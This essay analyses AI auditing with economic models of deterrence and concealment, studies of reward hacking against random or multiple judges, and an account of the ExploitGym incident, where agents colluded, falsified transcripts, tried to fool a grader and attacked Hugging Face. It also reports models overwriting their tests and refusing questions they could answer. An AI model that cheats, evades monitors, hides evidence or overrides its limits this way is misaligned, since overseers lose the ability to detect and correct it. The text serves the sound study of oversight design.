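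### How more checks can catch fewer violations

In the model, stronger auditing deters some violations, but agents that still break the rules conceal more. The chance of catching these agents can therefore fall as auditing increases.

Suppose the software company's AI loses 9 and forfeits its gain whenever a monitor catches it. A check finds a violation 50% of the time, or 10% of the time if the AI conceals it, but concealment lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5. The AI can gain from a violation in 200 of the 4,000 daily changes, with a gain of 0.6 in half of them and 1 in the other half. The table shows the average value of a violation to the AI, compared with zero for complying.

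| Checking rate and choice | Gain of 0.6 | Gain of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, not concealed | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10%, concealed | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 20%, not concealed | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| 20%, concealed | −0.09 | 0.30 |

At a checking rate of 10%, the AI violates openly in all 200 changes, and the company catches 5% of the violations, or 10 a day. If the company doubles the rate to 20%, the AI complies in the 100 less tempting changes and conceals its violations in the other 100, and the company catches 2% of the violations, or 2 a day.

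The extra checks have halved the number of violations, but the company's figures overstate the improvement. If the company still assumes that a check finds half of all violations, it will estimate that there are 20 a day when there are 100. As Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a falling detection rate doesn't mean the underlying problem has gone away. The company could test its monitors on violations it plants itself, but this would help only if it hid them as well as the AI does.

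Gans and Holden also show that more auditing can increase the harm each remaining violator does to third parties. If every missed violation does 100 units of harm, total harm is 19,000 at a checking rate of 10% and 9,800 at 20%. But if each act of concealment does another 100 units, perhaps because the AI tampers with somebody else's systems, the total at 20% is 19,800, slightly more than at 10%.

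### When rare checks are enough

Let *k* be what the AI spends on concealment, *d* the detection rate that remains, and *S* everything it loses when a monitor catches it, including the gain *g*. To make the AI indifferent between this violation and complying, the company needs a checking rate of

*p* = (*g* − *k*) / (*dS*).

For the more tempting changes, *S* is 10. Deterring an open violation still requires a rate of 20%, and deterring a concealed one requires 0.5/(0.1 × 10) = 50%. The company has to deter both, so it needs 50%. Gans and Holden call the highest required rate the deterrence threshold.

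If the company could raise *S* to 100, the threshold would fall to 5%. In the model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn the draw before it acts, and the provider can raise the sanction beyond the loss of the task's reward. A human offender's wealth limits how large a fine can usefully be, whereas an AI provider writes the penalty into the training objective and can, at least in theory, make it as large as it likes.

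Now suppose the AI can erase all the evidence by giving up 0.5 of its payoff. The violation is then worth 0.5 to the AI whatever the checking rate or sanction, because the company never catches it. Gans and Holden prove that no audit probability or sanction can deter every type of agent if an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation. The provider then has to protect the evidence, reduce the gain, or make concealment harder.

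Concealment can also keep large sanctions from deterring the AI, even if it leaves some evidence. Suppose each extra 0.1 the AI spends on concealment cuts the detection rate by another factor of ten, so that spending 0.6 lowers it to 1% and spending 0.9 lowers it to 0.001%. After spending 0.9, the AI still has a net gain of 0.1, so no checking rate would deter it unless the sanction were at least 10,000.

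Economists studied concealment by people long before this. In 1990 Arun Malik modelled offenders who pay to reduce their chance of getting caught, as drivers do when they buy radar detectors. He found that the largest possible fine isn't always best, because it can encourage too much of this spending. Gans and Holden also cite a 2008 model by Eric Langlais in which tougher enforcement can produce fewer arrests even as crime rises.

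A driver has to pay for the radar detector, but an AI may conceal violations using the software company's computing time. If the company supplies all of that time, the AI's private cost *k* could be close to zero even when concealment uses a lot of it. In the example, a *k* of zero would raise the threshold from 50% to 100%. A limit on computing time would help only if the AI needed that time for something else it valued.

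### Random scoring and aversion to risk

A provider can randomize how it scores the agent's work instead of randomizing audits. Ederer and colleagues studied a coin toss between scoring rules, which balances effort only if the agent dislikes risk. Gans and Holden treat that dislike as something the provider can choose, for example by training the agent on the square root of its score.

But an agent can get equal scores on two tests without doing equally well on both tasks. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the company scores a change for speed or for security, and a risk-averse agent ensures it would get 70 points either way. If 40 of its security points come from fooling the test, its real performance is 70 for speed and only 30 for security. The provider should therefore set the agent's risk aversion based on its real performance, which the provider may be able to measure only occasionally.

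Risk aversion can also deter cheating. Suppose a lenient evaluator gives an exploit 12 points and a strict one gives it 1, while honest work gets 6 from both. If a fair coin flip decides which evaluator scores the output, the exploit averages 6.5 points, so an agent that maximizes its average score will cheat. An agent trained on the square root of its score will be honest, because the exploit then averages 2.23 and honest work averages 2.45.

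This fails if concealment works well enough. If concealing the exploit lost the AI one point but raised the strict evaluator's score from 1 to 8, the exploit would earn a net 11 or 7, depending on the evaluator. Both are higher than the 6 for honest work, so no amount of caution would favour honest work. In the model, some finite level of risk aversion deters an exploit exactly when the exploit's score from the evaluator that would expose it, minus the points lost to concealment, is lower than the score for honest work.

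Agents that cheat anyway may conceal more if they are more cautious. Suppose concealment raises the strict score from 1 to 4 but takes two points off the agent's score whichever monitor checks the output. The exploit's average then falls from 6.5 to 6, so an agent that cares only about the average wouldn't conceal. But the average square root rises from 2.23 to 2.29, so a cautious agent that was going to cheat would accept the lower average to improve its worst case.

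### Credit for stopping

Some tasks have no authorized solution. If the AI scores zero for stopping and no worse than zero for cheating, it loses nothing by trying to cheat. Even if the company checked every attempt and caught 95% of the cheating, an attempt would still be worth 0.05 on average, assuming undetected cheating scores 1. Gans and Holden prove that, under these conditions, an unauthorized attempt that requires no effort or resources is never worse than stopping, and is strictly better unless detection is certain.

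The provider can change this by giving credit to an agent that stops and reports that it can't do the task. In the example where spending 0.5 erases all the evidence, a credit slightly above 0.5 makes stopping better than a concealed violation. With a penalty of 9, checking 10% of the time would then be enough to deter open violations too. No audit or sanction could work here without the credit. In a 2009 model by Jonathan Nussim and Avraham Tabbach, a better legal alternative similarly reduces both crime and avoidance.

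The credit for stopping can't be too high, though. An agent that gets 0.5 for stopping and 1 for a correct answer has a reason to give up on any task it thinks it has less than a 50% chance of solving. An overseer could mix in tasks it knows are solvable and see how often the agent gives up on those.

Getting an AI to confess is harder after it has violated a rule. Suppose the AI has gained 1 from a violation. It can confess and accept a fine, or it can keep quiet, give up 0.5 to conceal the evidence, and face a 2% chance of losing 10. Keeping quiet leaves it with 0.3 on average, so it will confess only if the fine is at most 0.7. But with any fine below 1, the AI still gains by violating the rule and then confessing.

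No single fine for confessing achieves both aims. The provider could instead raise the sanction for continued concealment from 10 to more than 25, which would make keeping quiet worse than confessing and being fined 1. But if the concealment left no evidence, keeping quiet would be worth 0.5 no matter how large the sanction was.

### The Hugging Face incident

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do.

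*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' behaviour in detail. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon discovered how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this grader, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, largely to find out how the scoring worked.

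The grader they were trying to fool didn't exist, since OpenAI's version checked only the string. The agents could have submitted it and passed.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

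### How well the model fits the incident

Gans and Holden conclude that the sanction was too small and that OpenAI fixed the grader too early, while the evidence of the main violation still existed. The published investigations best support the point about the sanction. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. Agents got no credit for stopping on such a task, and they expected cheating to lead to disqualification at worst.

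Some agents called themselves "poisoned" once the secret string had appeared in their transcripts, because they expected the grader to find it. Wijk and colleagues describe poisoned agents that agreed to risky experiments likely to ruin their own runs, including one with a very large budget left that judged its own utility "maybe already near zero". But another agent dropped a planned experiment after deciding that the experiment was more likely to spoil its result than to help. The model would predict both choices.

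But the agents also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and often described this as helping their peers. The model leaves this out because it has a single agent that compares its own payoffs. It also takes the agent's objective as given. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main AI model, and that training then reinforced them. A larger sanction at test time might have had little effect on habits the agents had already learned.

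The conclusion about timing is less certain. Even if OpenAI had chosen the grader at random after the agents finished, the agents might still have expected a strict check and prepared for it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident with a large population of agents, finds that the decision to attack depends on what agents believe about the grader, not on what it actually does. Switching on the strict check would therefore not have changed the attack. If OpenAI had convinced the agents that there was no such check, they would have had no reason to attack, but the benchmark could not have detected cheating.

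The evidence appears to have survived. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in roughly 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, but these were all small, obvious tests. They found no case of an agent successfully editing its record afterwards, though they can't rule out subtler changes and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Their investigation ends on 13 July, before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

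The evidence may have survived partly because the agents misjudged what a grader would read. They worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, where many discussed the cheating openly. On Gans and Holden's account, an overseer who began punishing agents for what they wrote there would give them a reason to hide their reasoning too.

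Evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it. The June alert led responders to the agents' message board while there was still time to stop the run. In the model, every audit that finds a violation leads to the sanction. But an overseer that investigates an alert and then lets the run continue has an effective detection rate of zero.

### What counts as a sanction for an AI

A fine hurts a person because they want the money for other things. An AI has no such wealth, so a sanction in training is a lower reward instead, which changes the model's weights to make the punished behaviour less likely. This works even if the model fears nothing, but the model has to be sanctioned often enough. The audits in Wang and colleagues' experiment were probably too rare for that.

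After training, a sanction is only something the agent expects. Telling an agent that it will lose a million points has no effect unless training has made it care about points, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its actions. This weakens their claim that a provider can scale sanctions freely, because the provider sets the size of the penalty in the training objective but only indirectly controls what the trained model pursues.

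A sanction also has to leave the agent with something to lose. Once an agent believes it has been disqualified, further violations carry no added penalty, as the poisoned agents showed. A provider could take away part of an agent's credit after a first violation and the rest if the agent continues, or let the agent recover some credit by reporting what it did. None of the agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined tried to alert a human, and at most six considered it.

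Sanctions may not be the main reason models stay honest. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested theories from criminology on AI models that could cheat at a task. One sentence stating the rule ended the cheating in every model, with or without pressure to succeed. The study attributes this to the models accepting the rule as a norm, and distinguishes it from a hint about an auditor, which relies on fear of sanctions.

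Adding such a sentence to every agent's instructions would be easy, but the ExploitGym agents already had one. Their instructions clearly told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Many of those agents faced impossible tasks, worked for days and could see their peers cheating, so a rule that agents follow in a short experiment may not be one they follow under those conditions. The study also found that an evaluation relying on the agent's own report would miss most of the cheating, although one model, Kimi K3, disclosed every violation.

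### Violations that return in a new form

An offender who is caught can also change the violation until the monitor no longer recognises it. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model this with a regulator and a firm in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. After each sanction, the firm can stop the harmful practice or pay to redesign it. If it redesigns the practice, the regulator has to detect the new version.

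In a simplified version, a violation earns the firm 1 a day until the regulator detects it. The firm then pays a fine of 4, and a redesign costs 3. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting the violation each day, each version lasts 10 days on average and earns 10. This is more than the 7 the firm pays for the fine and redesign, so it keeps redesigning and the harm never stops.

If the regulator raises the daily chance to 14%, each version lasts about 7.1 days, still just long enough to pay for another redesign. The regulator handles about 40% more cases but prevents no harm. At 15%, a version lasts 6.7 days and earns less than 7, the combined cost of the fine and redesign, so the firm stops after the first detection. Above 25%, a version earns less than the fine alone, so the firm complies from the start.

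These three outcomes correspond to the equilibria that Jin and colleagues call persistent redesign, harm until recognition, and full compliance. A modest investment in monitoring can therefore add to the regulator's workload without reducing harm, and only a larger one changes the firm's behaviour. If the firm uses AI to make redesigns cheaper, the regulator has to do more. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign from 3 to 1 would raise the required daily chance from about 14% to 20%.

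Redesign probably takes little effort for an AI agent that can rewrite its code in seconds. If the software company responds to each catch by teaching its monitor to recognise that one trick, it could easily end up in the position of the regulator at 14%. A larger penalty for repeat violations would help, as would a monitor that recognises the purpose of a change and not just its form.

The number of engineers matters too. In the earlier example, a monitor that caught 32 of 40 violations a day also raised 198 false alarms. If the company's engineers could read only 115 of those 230 flags, chosen at random, they would confirm 16 violations. If the company then made the monitor more sensitive, so that it flagged 90% of violations but also 10% of acceptable changes, there would be 432 flags a day, and the same engineers would confirm only about 10 violations. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude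 that when people have limited time to review an AI's flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the AI looks.

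## What happens when an AI is trained against random monitors

When the software company checks a finished code change, it draws one monitor at random, and the AI has to act before it knows which one. In training, the AI produces thousands of outputs, each checked by a randomly drawn monitor, and every verdict changes the AI slightly. These changes add up over all the draws, so the AI never has to guess which monitor it will face.

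Suppose the company draws monitor *j* with probability *x*<sub>j</sub>, and the monitor gives output *y* a score of *r*<sub>j</sub>(*y*). In basic reinforcement learning, the output then shifts the model's weights θ in proportion to

*r*<sub>j</sub>(*y*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*).

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the model produces *y*, and the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the direction that makes *y* more likely. The draw comes after the output, so it affects only the score. The average shift over all possible draws is

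(Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub>(*y*)) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*).

The company would get exactly this shift if it ran every monitor and averaged their scores. Training therefore favours outputs that score well on average across the monitors, and randomization adds only noise.

Training against the mixture can still work better than training against either monitor alone. Suppose a code change earns a reward of 1 if it passes both its tests and the monitor, and 0 otherwise. Honest work passes the tests 70% of the time, and each monitor wrongly flags 5% of acceptable changes, so honest work earns 0.665 on average. Violations always pass the tests. Violation 2 earns 0.80 if A checks everything, and violation 1 earns 0.70 if B does, both more than honest work. With the 5/12 draw, each violation earns only 0.45, so training favours honest work. This may not hold on hard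 tasks. If honest work passed the tests only 40% of the time, it would earn 0.38, less than either violation.

Training can also favor some forms of a violation over others. There are many ways to rig a test, for example, and a monitor may always catch one and always miss another. With the 5/12 draw, a form that only A misses earns 0.42 on average and one that only B misses earns 0.58, both less than honest work earns in the 70% case. But a form that both miss earns 1 every time. If the monitors' errors are independent, both miss 7% of the forms of violation 1 and 16% of the forms of violation 2. An AI in training can drift toward these forms, and the detection rate can then fall from 55% to close to zero.

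The noise doesn't prevent this. When A and B disagree about an output, the random draw gives its reward a variance of 5/12 × 7/12, or about 0.24. Over 1,000 similar outputs, the average reward would typically be within 0.016 of its expected value. When both monitors pass an output, the draw adds no noise, so it doesn't slow the AI's drift toward a blind spot the monitors share.

All this assumes that the AI can't tell which monitor will score it. If each monitor came with its own recognisable instructions, for example, training could teach the AI a separate trick for each.

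### Randomly dropping criteria

The most detailed evidence on random scoring in training comes from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A single judge scored each answer against a rubric of about 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. At each training step, the researchers removed a random subset of the criteria from the reward, which is much like drawing from many similar monitors.

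The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science questions. Every 20 training steps, the training judge, gpt-4o-mini, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of benchmark questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as gpt-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to score every training answer.

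Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would not explain this divergence. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model and questions | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
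| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score a model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. On science questions, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score late in training than dropping none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

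Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Only one setting was repeated: two 4B medical runs with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The table shows the higher score. The medical gains could easily be chance. The science gains are more convincing because they are mostly larger and all in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout may help because the noise it adds falls more heavily on shortcuts. Suppose one answer beats the others by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only 1.6 for the second. Noisier rewards may slow learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion might spread more slowly than a broad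 improvement. The researchers present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

With GRPO, their training method, the average signal only approximates that of the full rubric. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and usually divides their scores by the group's standard deviation, and that deviation depends on the criteria that remain.

GRPO compares answers with each other, so all 16 answers to a prompt shared one draw of criteria. With separate draws, an answer could beat the others just by getting easier criteria. An overseer who randomizes monitors in this kind of training should likewise make one draw per prompt, so that no answer wins because it got a more lenient monitor.

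Some criteria were near-duplicates, so when one was dropped, the others still rewarded the same shortcut. If a rubric has three copies of a criterion and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, but lowered it by 1.1 in the other pair of 4B medical runs.

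### Which loophole training finds first

Knowing how often a judge accepts each of its loopholes isn't enough to predict which one a model will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven AI judges, some of which accepted certain kinds of empty answer as correct. The model almost never produced these answers by itself, so the researchers first taught it to produce them occasionally.

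The prediction was that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the model produces the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. This was correct in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6 of those runs. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

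If this holds for random judges too, what matters is the judges' average acceptance rate, weighted by how often each is chosen. One judge in the study accepted two kinds of empty answer on 63% and 61% of problems, and another accepted them on 13% and 37%. Choosing between these judges with a fair coin would give acceptance rates of 38% and 49%. Assuming the model produces both kinds equally often, exploitation would start about 30% later than with the weaker judge alone, but about 25% earlier than with the better judge alone.

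Choosing a judge at random would work better if the judges had different weaknesses. If each accepted only one of the patterns, a fair coin would halve the exposure to each pattern and roughly double the time before exploitation. That delay could be enough to prevent exploitation in a short training run. In the main 300-step runs, no pattern that would have earned fewer than about 1.9 rewards per step at the start became a problem, though one might in a longer run.

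The AI exploited the monitors only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar pattern on coding tasks. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems and in 60% of runs on easier ones. Including problems the AI can solve may therefore protect an overseer more than adding another judge.

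Judges can fail quickly even when the model doesn't give empty answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how much more often a judge accepted wrong answers as training went on, using 12 pairings of small models and judges. The increase reached 30% of the maximum possible after 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing. At 64 answers per step, that is roughly 800 to 3,100 answers, fewer than the software company's agent produces in a day. The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions that contained an error.

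Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less. But three judges of similar size, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, ended up at 37%, 67% and 85% of the maximum increase. With differences this large, finding a better judge could easily help more than mixing several poor ones.

### Do several judges help?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against whole judges drawn at random and compared it with the same model trained against one fixed judge. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, can pick a judge's prompt at random for each call, so that a model can't adapt to one fixed prompt. The averaging argument suggests the model could still adapt to the average of the prompts.

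In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4B model on school mathematics, with the reward based on how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed in longer training as the model found wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Averaging the scores of four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Picking one evaluator at random would give roughly the same average reward with more noise, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent the collapse.

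A rare but much better check did help. The collapse largely disappeared when the evaluator could see the correct answer in just 1% of cases. Rentschler and Roberts think these cases kept the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting. The evaluator was the model being trained, so that standard could change during training.

The size of the penalty may also matter, because the reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of "Yes". If an evaluator that sees the right answer gives a wrong solution a probability of only 0.01%, the penalty is about 9.2. When this happens 1% of the time, the average penalty is 0.092, while raising the probability from 95% to 99% in the other cases gains only about 0.04. This is more encouraging for rare checks than the earlier reward-model experiment, in which auditing 2% of answers barely helped.

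Training with several judges can also teach an AI the wrong idea of what work is acceptable. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) rewarded models for answering factual questions correctly or saying "I don't know" when unsure. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named twelve capitals of former states in the 750 training questions, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. When the trained model was given new questions, it refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. It still named nearly all of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

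An equally strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of such questions. Because the judges mostly rejected the same right answers, picking one judge at random would probably have caused much the same loss.

Even one bad judge in a varied pool might do damage. When Yue and Vance set the verdicts by hand, rejecting four of the twelve answers instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85%. This is only loosely comparable, because rejecting the same four answers every time isn't quite the same as rejecting all twelve a third of the time. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the damage, so an overseer would have to look at results for each kind of question.

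Evidence is mixed on whether tricks learned against one judge work on others. Wang had a Llama judge rescore wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges, and they fooled it only partly or hardly at all. In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, accuracy dropped by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges that were not. Wang's result suggests that a varied pool may help. But training an AI against the whole pool would reward tricks that work on every member, and neither experiment tested such training.

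An overseer who can run every judge can do better than averaging their scores by giving a high reward only when the judges broadly agree that the answer is good. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this kind of cautious scoring with reward models. With a common training algorithm, it typically outperformed a single reward model, and adding a suitable penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated the late decline. In the example with A and B, a violation that only one monitor misses would earn nothing if both had to pass it, instead of 0.42 or 0.58 under the random draw. A violation that both miss would still earn 1.

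The overseer could also keep one judge and change how the AI learns. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize large gradients during training. This steers the model away from narrow peaks in the judge's score, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its reward. Such peaks are more likely to be the judge's mistakes. The method prevented a model from hacking its judge on mathematics problems, but the theory behind it doesn't cover mistakes that extend over a wide range of answers.

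### Errors that an AI can't learn

Wong and colleagues also tested monitors whose mistakes had no pattern. They simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by flipping some correct labels at random. Their coding model could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded it. The 70% and 90% simulated monitors prevented this at least as well as realistic monitors with similar or higher accuracy. Most runs with the realistic monitors still ended in cheating.

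This fits the averaging argument. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy catches every form of cheating 90% of the time, so the AI gains nothing by switching forms. A realistic monitor with the same accuracy may always catch most forms and never catch a few, and training steers the AI toward those few. An overseer can't build the simulated monitor without already having the correct labels. But a pool of monitors that miss different forms would come closer to it than any one of them alone, which is the strongest argument for picking monitors at random during training.

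The average penalty also has to be large enough. Penalties of half the reward for a correct answer failed to stop the cheating, as did monitors with thresholds that made them flag too rarely. The model learned to cheat despite occasional penalties. Choosing monitors at random can also make the average penalty too small. If only one monitor catches a certain violation and it checks 10% of outputs, the average penalty for that violation is a tenth of what it would be if that monitor checked everything.

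Larger penalties carry their own risk. When the monitor supplied more of the reward, models cheated less, but those trained against probes also changed their internal activations more in ways that lowered the probe's score. With the heaviest graded penalties, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Discarding flagged outputs instead of penalizing them avoided the change in activations, but models could still exploit violations that the probe had missed from the start.

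### When the monitor is learning too

So far the monitors have stayed the same while the AI changed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* trains both sides. A solver produces answers, and an auditor decides which ones to challenge. The solver gains Ω from misbehaving, but its reward is lower by Δ if an audit catches it. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for a catch, pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for each audit and loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for a false alarm. As in the basic inspection game, the only equilibrium is mixed:

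share of good answers = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

audit rate = Ω / Δ.

If an auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer and loses 1 per audit and nothing extra for false alarms, 90% of answers are good in equilibrium. If Ω is 1 and Δ is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers.

The designer can in principle set both rates by choosing the rewards, but training may not settle there. The rates may instead circle around the equilibrium, as in the simulated inspection game described earlier. The researchers therefore let the rewards change during training, to try to keep the solver and auditor near a state in which the solver behaves and the auditor rarely needs to act. No fixed rewards would keep them there.

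The experiment used two copies of a 7B coding model, a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor could then write one test meant to expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, kept its choice for 75 training steps of each model, and then used the results to choose again. Its choices were partly random, but only so that it would keep trying alternatives. The models had time to adapt to each set of rewards.

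With adaptive rewards, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best fixed alternative ended at 59.8%, and the study reports this difference as a 52% cut in coding hallucinations. Partway through training under that alternative, the auditor declined to challenge 99.7% of answers, because correct programs had become so common that looking for bugs no longer increased its reward.

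Much of the improvement came from the solver abstaining more, and it was reasonably selective about which tasks it skipped. When the researchers forced it to answer those tasks, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all tasks. On a separate coding benchmark, the solver made 32% fewer wrong submissions than with a simple fixed reward, but it also completed fewer tasks. Each method had only one training run, so it's hard to know whether adaptive rewards would reliably produce the same result.

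The study also proposes random checks to keep the auditor honest. Every answer that the auditor flags goes to a stronger judge, and so does each unflagged answer with a small probability ρ. The draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward, so not flagging is no longer risk-free for the auditor. The randomness is useful here because it changes the average reward, and it requires much less judging than sending every answer to the judge.

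The strength of this deterrent depends on the auditor. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and ρ is 5%. The judge receives 62% of bad answers and 14.5% of good ones. If the judge is right 90% of the time in both cases, a bad answer is 54 percentage points more likely to be penalized than a good one, so the penalty has to be at least 1.8 times the gain from misbehaving. If the auditor stopped flagging anything, the difference would fall to 4 points, and the penalty would have to be at least 25 times the gain.

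The researchers haven't yet tested this protocol. It would at least let an overseer tell a lazy auditor from a well-behaved solver. Both result in few flags, but only the lazy auditor leaves many errors for the random review to find.

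## The cost in consistency

When an overseer draws monitors at random, identical outputs can get different verdicts. If two teams ask the software company's agent for the same fix and get the same code, monitor A might flag one copy while monitor B passes the other. One team then waits for an engineer and the other doesn't, only because their code went to different monitors.

Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the probability of drawing monitor *j*, and *f*<sub>j</sub> the probability that it flags a particular output. The output's average flag rate is

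*m* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub>.

Two independent checks disagree if the first flags the output and the second passes it, or the other way round. Each of these has probability *m*(1 − *m*), so the checks disagree with probability

2*m*(1 − *m*).

If A always flags a borderline output and B never does, *m* is 5/12 with the 5/12 draw, and two checks of that output give conflicting verdicts 2 × 5/12 × 7/12 ≈ 49% of the time.

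Some disagreement would occur without any draw, because people and AI models don't always give the same verdict twice. The variance of a verdict has two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>(*f*<sub>j</sub> − *m*)².

The first sum measures noise within monitors, and the second measures differences between them. If the overseer picked one monitor with the same odds and then kept it for every check, the noise would remain, but the differences would no longer make two checks disagree. Random assignment therefore adds only twice the second sum to the disagreement between checks.

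For the borderline output, the first sum is zero and the draw causes all the disagreement. If A flags an output 90% of the time and B flags it 30% of the time, two checks disagree just as often, in 49.5% of cases, but noise accounts for 32 of those percentage points and the draw for 17.5. An overseer has to run each monitor several times on the same outputs to separate noise from the effect of the draw.

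Most harmless changes aren't borderline, so the overall rate is much lower. Suppose A and B each wrongly flag 5% of the company's 3,960 acceptable daily changes, each flags the same ones every time, and their errors are independent. The monitors would disagree about 9.5% of acceptable changes. Rerunning the whole day with fresh draws would change the verdict on about 183 of them, or 4.6%. But the first run would wrongly flag only 198, and the rerun would clear about 91 of those, so a team with a wrongly flagged change would have nearly an even chance of a different result.

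### Conferences and courts

In 2021, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent 10% of its submitted papers to two independent committees without telling the reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees reached conflicting decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% on average, so the formula gives a disagreement rate of 35.1% if every paper had the same chance of acceptance. The actual rate is lower because the committees agreed about many of the weaker papers. Even so, the other committee rejected about half the papers that one committee accepted.

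Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to what a monitor does. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees disagreed about only 39 of the 882 papers, or 4.4%, yet most flags depended on which committee read the paper. An overseer whose monitors rarely flag anything could miss this problem by looking only at the overall disagreement rate. The experiment can't separate noise from differences between reviewers, since the same committee might have decided differently on another day.

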